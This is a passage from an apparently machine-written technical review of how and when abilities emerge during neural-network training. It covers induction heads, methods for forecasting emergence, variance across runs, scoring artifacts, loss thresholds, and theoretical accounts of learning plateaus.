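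The formula is useful only if an induction head forms, and none did with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Aoyama and colleagues varied two properties of the data to find out what it must contain for one to form. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same passage. Reliability is the share of these repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of the four, A and E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

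They trained 60 models on sequences generated from real word-pair statistics, each with a different combination of the two. The boundary between success and failure was roughly

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

If half of all tokens are repeats, a reliability of 0.2 is enough for a head to learn the attention pattern, but if only one token in a hundred is a repeat, the reliability has to be about 0.9. No head learned the pattern when each token in the underlying language was independent of the one before it, even when the share of repeats and the reliability were both 0.9.

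In natural text, passages with more repeated pairs made the induction head stronger and its rise steeper, but the rise did not begin significantly earlier. Zucchet and colleagues had found that repetition makes an ability appear sooner. The results may differ partly because Zucchet and colleagues recorded when accuracy reached 5 per cent, and a steeper rise reaches any fixed level earlier even if it starts at the same time.

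### Forecasting a single run

A formula based on training settings makes the same forecast for every run with those settings. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, instead used a progress measure to predict individual runs. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on the same artificial language from different random starts, and they learned to copy repeated sequences after 5,650 to 7,400 steps.

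The forecast relied on the previous-token head, the first-layer half of the induction circuit. Once such a head put a tenth of its attention on the previous token, the rule predicted that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 steps later. Howe set this interval using 15 of the runs, and it was right for all of the other 15. The rule, fixed in advance, was also right for all ten runs of a wider model and for nine of ten in a different artificial language. A threshold on the training loss ranked the original 30 runs equally well, but the loss crossed it only about 50 steps before copying appeared, when the loss was already dropping.

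The fixed delay gave wrong predictions when the timescale of training changed. When Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size, the gap between the warning and the ability became about 2.3 times as long. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the warning typically came 84 per cent of the way from the start of training to the ability, so the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the time of the warning. In a final test at a new learning rate, the ability appeared within the interval predicted from this ratio in all five runs.

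To check the rule for false alarms, Howe trained models that could not learn to copy, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The rule gave no false alarms for these models. But in another language, where knowing the previous token was useful in itself, the previous-token head formed in all ten models that could not learn to copy, and the rule gave a false alarm every time. Howe eliminated these false alarms by also requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same checkpoint.

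In the Pythia models, the previous-token head was visible after 1.07 billion training tokens, but the models could not yet copy. They could by the next public checkpoint, at 2.1 billion. Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens for Pythia's settings, which is somewhat too early. The smallest Pythia model that Howe examined later lost much of its induction head, so correctly predicting when an ability will appear does not guarantee that it will last.

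This method works because researchers already understand the induction circuit. Howe concedes that most abilities a developer would want to forecast have no known precursor.

### Many runs of the same model

Induction heads are unusually consistent in when they appear. Baherwani and colleagues found that other abilities in Pythia appear at widely differing times, and never appear in some runs. Zhao and colleagues studied this variation by training 200 transformers of each size, with different random starts, to add numbers of up to 35 digits. They then tested the models on 40-digit numbers.

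At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one scoring near the bottom of the scale and the other near the top. As the models grew, the average result and the share of runs with more than 20 per cent accuracy mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from low to high at a particular size.

Training only one model of each size can make such a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose that five models of increasing size have a 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent chance of learning an ability. If a researcher trains each model once, there is a 57 per cent chance of seeing a single switch from failure to success, which may fall between any two neighbouring sizes. There is a 41 per cent chance that at least one model fails although a smaller one succeeded. Neither pattern would show how steadily the underlying probability rises.

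Some changes were also sudden across the whole group of runs. Models with one layer never succeeded on the longer numbers, however wide they were, and a group of highly successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. It is well below the size at which most runs succeed, so the size at which a single run first shows an ability can be much larger than the size the ability requires.

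Training a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive. Zhao and colleagues therefore took Qwen2.5, an open model, gave its last attention layer and its output layer new random weights, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They repeated this 80 times for each setting. With 10 per cent MMLU data, runs of the version with half a billion weights ended either near 0 per cent accuracy or at 25 per cent and above. Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, so the main difference between the two groups of runs was whether the model had learned to answer in the required format. The version with 1.5 billion weights reached about 25 per cent or more in every run. These runs shared most of their starting weights, so they may not vary in the same way as models trained from scratch.

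A forecast for an ability should be a probability distribution. It might give a 20 per cent chance that the ability appears by step 20,000, a 60 per cent chance that it appears by step 50,000, and a 15 per cent chance that it does not appear during training. Developers can estimate these probabilities by training a small model repeatedly. A developer who trains a large model only once cannot judge the distribution for one ability from that single run, but can check whether, across many abilities, the predicted events happened about as often as forecast.

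### Does the jump come from the scoring?

Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that many of the jumps come from the scoring. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) illustrates this objection with the function xⁿ, which can seem to rise suddenly when researchers measure it at only a few points.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the score is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power:

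| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answers fully right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On a test of 200 questions with ten-token answers, a model with 50 per cent accuracy per token would most likely get no answer entirely right, so it would seem to lack the ability altogether. A forecaster could extrapolate accuracy per token, which changes more smoothly, and convert the result into a share of correct answers, but the conversion magnifies errors. If the predicted accuracy per token is 93 per cent, give or take two points, the share of correct answers could be from 39 to 60 per cent.

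This explanation accounts for some jumps, but not all. Zhao and colleagues report that Schaeffer and colleagues found that 8 per cent of the datasets with strong jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, remained emergent. In the addition task, the two groups of runs stayed separate when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer. The loss on MMLU also had two peaks. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues still saw jumps on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, when they measured the probability of the correct answer. They add that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice.

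Neither side of this dispute settles how an ability develops within a single training run. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports that performance on some tasks jumped between final models of different sizes but improved gradually during training, though the measurements were noisy.

### Using weaker models to predict stronger ones

If abilities depend mainly on how well a model predicts text, a forecaster can use training loss instead of model size or training time to predict when they will appear. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models with the same loss performed similarly on a range of tasks, regardless of their size and amount of training data, as long as they shared a corpus, a tokeniser and an architecture. On certain tasks, an ability appeared only once the loss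 had fallen below a threshold, even when performance was measured with continuous scores.

The overall loss is fairly easy to extrapolate, so a known threshold would let researchers estimate when the ability will appear. But they can see the threshold only after some model has crossed it. The loss also doesn't fully determine what a model can do. In Zhao and colleagues' Qwen experiment, the distribution of training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak, while the MMLU results split into groups. Du and colleagues' thresholds may therefore describe typical models better than individual runs.

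Snell and colleagues found a way to estimate a threshold before any model reaches it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task, makes the ability appear in weaker models, and more examples move the threshold further. They describe performance as

A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's loss before fine-tuning, E the threshold, B the level of guessing, and A the rate of improvement after the threshold. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

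E = k · (log D)^α + C

One method fits the unknown constants to weak models fine-tuned on different amounts of data, then extrapolates to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. This gives the threshold for models that have not been fine-tuned.

To test this, they used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA with 3 billion weights to predict when abilities would appear in the versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early they could make the prediction. For MMLU and for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they could do so using models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear. For CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests grammatical judgement, the models needed roughly half.

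An error of 0.1 nats can be large in practice. Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a set of programming problems that Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights almost always failed. The predicted threshold was about 0.15 nats below the loss of the largest model. They estimated that reaching it would take 325 billion weights (range 250 to 500 billion), more than four times as many as the largest model had. They could not check this forecast because no larger Llama 2 model existed.

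The method does not require knowledge of the circuit behind an ability, but it needs a suitable set of examples, so it cannot predict an ability that nobody has thought to test. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that is already there.

### Signals that need neither a circuit nor a task

Some researchers look for warnings that don't require naming the ability in advance. The method in *Hidden Breakthroughs* doesn't require a named ability, but it works only after training has finished. Kangaslahti and colleagues use checkpoints from the whole run to choose the directions along which they split the loss, and they discard directions along which the average loss ended up higher. The results could still suggest which examples to monitor in the next run.

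Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes a signal that researchers can compute while training is under way. It comes from a separate statistical model that describes the network's hidden vectors as a set of clusters and does not influence training. Let β be the precision of the clusters, which is one over their variance, and let σ² be the variance of the hidden vectors in the direction where they vary most. As long as β is below

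β_c = 1/σ²

the best arrangement nearby is to give all clusters the same centre. Above this value that arrangement becomes a saddle point, and the clusters can separate. Yang treats the crossing as the moment when the network's vectors first allow a division into groups.

In experiments on modular addition with p = 97, the crossing came at about step 37, long before test accuracy rose at about step 8,900. But the crossing did not predict generalisation, because the signal crossed at practically the same step in runs without weight decay, none of which had generalised by step 50,000. The ratio β/β_c even ended up higher in the runs without weight decay than in those that grokked.

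Weight decay predicted the wait. The network needed 8,900 steps at a weight decay of 1.0, 38,000 at 0.3, and 147,000 at 0.1. The times were roughly proportional to the weight decay (λ) raised to the power −1.23, slightly steeper than the 1/λ in earlier theories of grokking. A forecaster could use this relation only after measuring it in previous runs of the same kind, and the crossing would add little to it.

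The signal is harder to apply to language models. Hidden vectors in Pythia vary so much more in some directions than in others that the ratio is above 1 from the start, so there is no crossing to observe. In image models, the ratio departed from its normal course about eight epochs before the quality of the clusters visibly changed. But Yang trained each version only once and chose the thresholds afterwards. The early departure also preceded an improvement in one case and a decline in another, so it did not indicate which was coming.

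A signal of this kind needs to be tested on runs where the ability never appears, as Howe's work on grokking shows. Another label-free measure seemed to give a warning 34,200 steps in advance, but in a confirmation test with new runs, it gave false alarms for networks that never generalised. It had mostly been detecting which runs used a modified training procedure.

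## What the cases share and where they differ

The eight cases differ in what the network has to combine, how long it takes and how strong the evidence is:

| Case | What the network must combine | What sets the length of the wait | What the starting weights decide | Kind of suddenness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word associations | The current word and the next, later also earlier words | No plateau if embeddings are fixed | Almost nothing | None | Proved for the first steps, observed in small models |
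| Sparse parity | k input bits | Input length, to a power that grows with k | How soon a run succeeds | Abrupt learning, or grokking on a small training set | Proved for simplified networks, observed in many |
| Signal and noise | Nothing, since one vector predicts the label | Signal-to-noise ratio and number of examples | Which neuron learns first | Abrupt learning, with a threshold in the amount of data | Proved, threshold observed in a small transformer |
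| Many features | A sum of separate directions | Strength and starting overlap of each feature | The order of learning | Many abrupt steps within a smooth curve | Proved, with indirect evidence from text |
| Modular addition | Two numbers | Weight decay and the size of the weights | Which frequency each neuron learns | Grokking | Choice of frequency proved, grokking observed |
| One relevant token | An attention pattern and a mapping | Sequence length, dimension and repetition | Almost nothing | Abrupt learning | Derived for a simplified head, fitted in transformers |
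| Induction heads | Two attention layers and a copying step | Context length and number of labels | Small differences in timing | Abrupt learning, and in a one-layer relative a jump in data size | Proved for a small model, fitted in language models |
| Small transformers and Pythia | An attention pattern and the layers that use it | The time needed to find the pattern | When an ability appears, and whether it does | Abrupt learning, and more successful runs in larger models | Observed |

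Only the table of word associations, which is a single layer of weights, has no plateau. In the other cases, how fast the network learns depends on a quantity that starts small, which can be an initial weight, a weak correlation between a neuron's activity and the label, or the share of attention that one token among many receives. Two papers from 2026 attempt a theory of this pattern that does not depend on the task.

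### One form for all layers with small weights

Ziyin and colleagues start from a property that nearly every layer has. The neurons of an MLP are exchangeable, and so are the heads of an attention layer: swapping two of them, together with all their weights, leaves the output unchanged. Suppose also that the output depends smoothly on the weights, and that a unit (a neuron or a head) has zero gradient when all its own weights are zero. For small weights, the output is then approximately

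constant + Σ wᵢᵀ A(x) wᵢ

where wᵢ lists all the weights of unit i. The zero gradient removes the terms with a single weight and those that mix two units, and exchangeability makes the matrix A(x) the same for every unit. This is the neural quadratic form. The architecture affects it only through A(x), which researchers can calculate before training.

For a neuron that computes v·φ(u·x), the form gives φ′(0)·v·(u·x), where φ′(0) is the slope of φ at zero. This is the two-weight model with a vector in place of one weight.

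When the weights are small, softmax in an attention head gives each of N tokens a share of 1/N plus a correction proportional to the token's score, which is a product of query and key weights. The head then multiplies the weighted sum of the tokens by value and output weights. The quadratic term in the head's output therefore contains only the value and output weights, applied to the plain average of the tokens. The query and key weights first appear in a term that is a product of four weights. If every weight is about 0.01, the quadratic term is of order 0.0001 and the four-weight term is of order 0.00000001.

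This explains why attention learns late. The gradient of a value weight contains one other small weight, while the gradient of a query weight contains three. Ziyin and colleagues also calculate that when a head's value-output weights are fixed, its query-key weights have a quadratic form, so they can grow exponentially once the value-output weights are large. Chen, Lin and colleagues found these two stages in their one-layer transformer. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) finds a similar delay in a recall task with N ordinary tokens. The query-key weights start at zero and change only by order 1/N² in the early phase, so attention stays almost even.

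### Features as competing species

At this order, the output depends on the weights only through one matrix, the sum of wᵢwᵢᵀ over all units. The equation for this matrix involves no other property of the weights, so a very wide layer can follow the same training curve as a much narrower one. If the matrices A(x) of all examples also share the same principal directions, squared error gives one equation per feature:

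dz_k/dt = z_k · (r_k − Σ C_kj z_j)

The sum runs over all features j, including k itself. z_k is the current size of feature k, r_k measures how strongly it correlates with the target, and C_kj measures how much features k and j overlap. This is the Lotka–Volterra equation from ecology, where z_k is the population of species k and C_kj measures its competition with species j.

Without overlap, each feature follows the S-shaped curve of the two-weight model. In one experiment, Ziyin and colleagues used five features with r values of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and started every z at 0.00001. The equation gives half-way times of about 12, 22, 41, 75 and 140. Gradient descent followed the predicted curves, and the loss had a plateau before each drop. Smaller starting weights increase the gaps between these times.

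Overlap between two features can delay the weaker one or prevent it from being learned. Suppose feature A has r = 1, feature B has r = 0.8, and each limits its own growth with C = 1. Once A has reached its final size of 1, B grows at a rate of 0.8 minus their overlap. With no overlap, A does not affect B, as in Ren and colleagues' target. With an overlap of 0.5, the rate falls to 0.3 and B appears much later. With an overlap of 0.9, the rate is negative and B shrinks back towards zero. Qiu and colleagues found that spurious features delay core features in a similar way, but they studied parities with cross-entropy loss, which this equation does not cover.

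### Where the quadratic form fails

Ziyin and colleagues trained an MLP, a convolutional layer and two kinds of attention layer alongside their quadratic forms. With starting weights of size 0.01, each model and its quadratic form had almost identical curves under gradient descent, momentum and Adam. At 0.2 the curves clearly differed. A quadratic form generated the targets in these tests, which favours the approximation. When an ordinary MLP with large weights generated the targets, the match lasted for only about 100 of 2,000 steps, even with starting weights of size 0.001. On a more natural task, telling odd from even handwritten digits, the quadratic forms matched the original models in both training loss and test accuracy.

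A more serious limit is that the leading form of an MLP is linear in its input, so it cannot capture combinations of features. In sparse parity, no single bit correlates with the label, so every r_k is zero and this form predicts no learning. With a smooth activation function, the lowest term that can compute a product of k bits contains k input weights and one output weight. Even for k = 2, this term is a product of three small weights, and it grows faster than exponentially. Modular addition also needs such a product. Ziyin and colleagues observe plateaus that their theory does not explain and attribute them to these higher terms. They write down the general expansion but do not solve its training dynamics.

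The theorem also excludes ReLU, biases and normalisation layers, which are all common in transformers. If the features' strengths follow a power law, the theory gives the exponent of the loss curve, but it does not predict that loss curves will follow a power law in general. In an experiment with such features, the loss fell as predicted, but the loss of a standard MLP trained on the raw input did not follow a power law.

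### Solutions that use few units

Zhang, Saxe and Latham study the problem by analyzing saddle points. They call a solution simple if the architecture can express it with few units, which may be neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. Simple solutions are curves with few kinks for a ReLU network with one input, and low-rank matrices for a linear network.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham start with the best solution available to a network with one unit. A network with 100 units can copy it, for example by giving one unit the same weights and setting the others to zero. They prove that this copy also has zero gradient in the larger network, where it is usually a saddle point. They also prove that gradient flow preserves certain relations between units. For example, if a unit produces no output when its weights are zero, its weights stay at zero once they get there. A wide network can therefore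 behave like a narrow one for a long time. During a plateau, it leaves a saddle that uses h units and acts like a network with h + 1 units as it approaches the next saddle.

These results about saddles and preserved relations cover fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, including layers inside deep networks. The analysis of how training moves between saddles is narrower. It covers two-layer linear networks, quadratic networks and linear attention, and it finds two different causes of the stages:

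- In linear networks, the data separate the stages. All neurons turn towards the strongest direction together. With starting weights of 0.001 and a second direction half as strong, the weights along the second direction have reached only about 0.03 when those along the first are of order 1.
- In linear attention, the random start separates the stages, because the head that starts ahead outgrows the others.

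To test this, Zhang, Saxe and Latham made all directions equally strong. Every plateau except the first disappeared in linear networks, while the plateaus in linear attention became shorter but remained. The researchers also started linear networks from large, low-rank weights, far from any saddle. The loss fell immediately and only later reached plateaus, so an immediate drop is not a reliable sign of the lazy regime.

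The framework does not apply to every network that starts with small weights. Networks with smooth tanh activations first develop rank-one weights, as linear networks do. But nothing keeps them near the solutions of a one-neuron network afterwards, so they probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. For deep networks, there are simulations and a conjecture about which cause applies. It is also unknown whether the list of saddles is complete. If it were, a network at a plateau would always be using a solution that a narrower network could express.

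### Same functions, different number of drops

A comparison of two attention models shows how much training depends on how the weights are multiplied together. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, trained both models on in-context linear regression. Each sequence contains N pairs of a vector x and a number y = w·x, followed by a new x whose y the model must predict. Because w changes with every sequence, the model must infer it from the pairs.

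One version merges each head's query and key weights into a single matrix and multiplies it by a value weight. The other has separate query and key vectors, so its output is a product of three trainable factors. With enough heads, both can express the same functions, and both end up with approximately the least-squares solution.

With merged weights, the loss had one plateau and one drop. A single merged head can express the whole solution, so training passes only one saddle, at zero. If x varies equally in all directions, the exact solution for the training dynamics is again an S-shaped curve.

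With separate weights, the model learned one direction of x at a time, starting with the one in which x varied most. For a direction with variance λ, the weights of a head near zero follow

dv/dt = λ²v²

so the wait is proportional to 1/λ². In one experiment, x had four directions with variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and N was 31. From the same starting weights, the weakest direction would take 16 times as long as the strongest. The theory gives plateaus at losses of 1, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21 and a final loss of 0.14, and the simulations matched it. Stopping during a plateau leaves a model that performs regression using only the directions learned so far.

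Zhang, Singh and colleagues then let several query-key pairs share one value weight, as in a standard head. With eight directions, the loss had eight clear plateaus with one pair per head, four with two pairs and two with four pairs. Once the shared value weight has grown, the remaining pairs in that head learn quickly. Both models behaved much as before with softmax added, with the loss dropping once for merged weights and several times for separate ones.

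*Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) instead reports similar training dynamics for merged and separate weights. The results may be compatible, because a head with full-size query and key matrices shares one value weight among all its pairs, so it should have only one long plateau. But Im, Bietti, Nichani and their colleagues all use a single merged matrix for attention scores, so their models may lack plateaus that a standard transformer has.

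### How well the shared assumptions hold in transformers

Many of the proofs assume small starting weights, Gaussian or independent inputs, layers trained one at a time, exact gradients, and gradient descent instead of Adam. Experiments have tested some of these assumptions much more thoroughly than others.

In the regression experiments of Zhang, Singh and colleagues, the largest starting weights removed the plateaus, and the loss fell exponentially. Intermediate weights gave a mixture of exponential decay and a sudden drop, and they compare this mixed curve to the loss curves of language models forming induction heads. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues provide some evidence from one-layer softmax transformers, where leaving the lazy regime late seemed to control grokking. The repeated Pythia runs compare different random starts, so they do not test the effect of initialisation scale.

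Real text violates the assumption that inputs are independent, and this reverses at least one prediction. A longer context delays learning in the models of Zucchet and Muşat, but Aoyama and colleagues' language models needed fewer updates to form induction heads when the context was longer. Im and colleagues avoid the assumption by using the word statistics of the training text directly.

Proofs that assume layers are trained one at a time seem to predict the final weights more reliably than the order in which the layers learn. Small transformers trained with all layers at once reached the weights that Nichani and colleagues' layer-by-layer proof predicts. But in calculations of joint training, the second layer moves first, the reverse of the order in the proof. All the experiments used small models and synthetic data.

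Batch size affected the number of updates in Aoyama and colleagues' language models. It would not have done so with exact gradients, so sampling noise matters there. Sampling noise can also affect how well a network generalises, as in Tang and colleagues' image networks.

Adam also changes the timing. In Zucchet and colleagues' transformers, the plateau remained under Adam but was less sensitive to sequence length. Ziyin and colleagues' quadratic forms still matched small models trained with Adam, because these forms approximate the network itself. However, their equation for competing features assumes gradient descent, so it does not carry over to Adam.

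Muon, another optimiser, may remove the stages altogether. It adjusts each weight matrix's update so that weak directions move as fast as strong ones. Developers have used it to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed a simplified version on in-context regression with linear attention. In this setting, all heads grow at the same time and training passes no saddles. The time to learn a direction with variance λ is proportional to λ^(−1/3), so a direction with variance 0.1 takes only 1.6 times as long as one with variance 0.4, compared with 16 times as long under gradient descent.

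Dragutinović and colleagues also trained a two-layer softmax transformer to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, then tested it on steps of −2, which were not in the training data. With stochastic gradient descent, the model handled steps of −2 nearly as well as steps of 2, and it relied mostly on one head. With Muon, it learned the training sequences but did poorly on steps of −2, and it used the two heads more equally. The researchers suggest that learning features one after another helps a network find structure that several tasks share.

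This advantage depends on the data. In another experiment, images of handwritten digits contained an extra pixel whose position revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, a network trained with stochastic gradient descent was better than one trained with Muon at recognising digits in images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better, because gradient descent learned the pixel first. Dragutinović and colleagues did not test large models, and note that training at that scale with plain stochastic gradient descent is still too unstable for a direct comparison.
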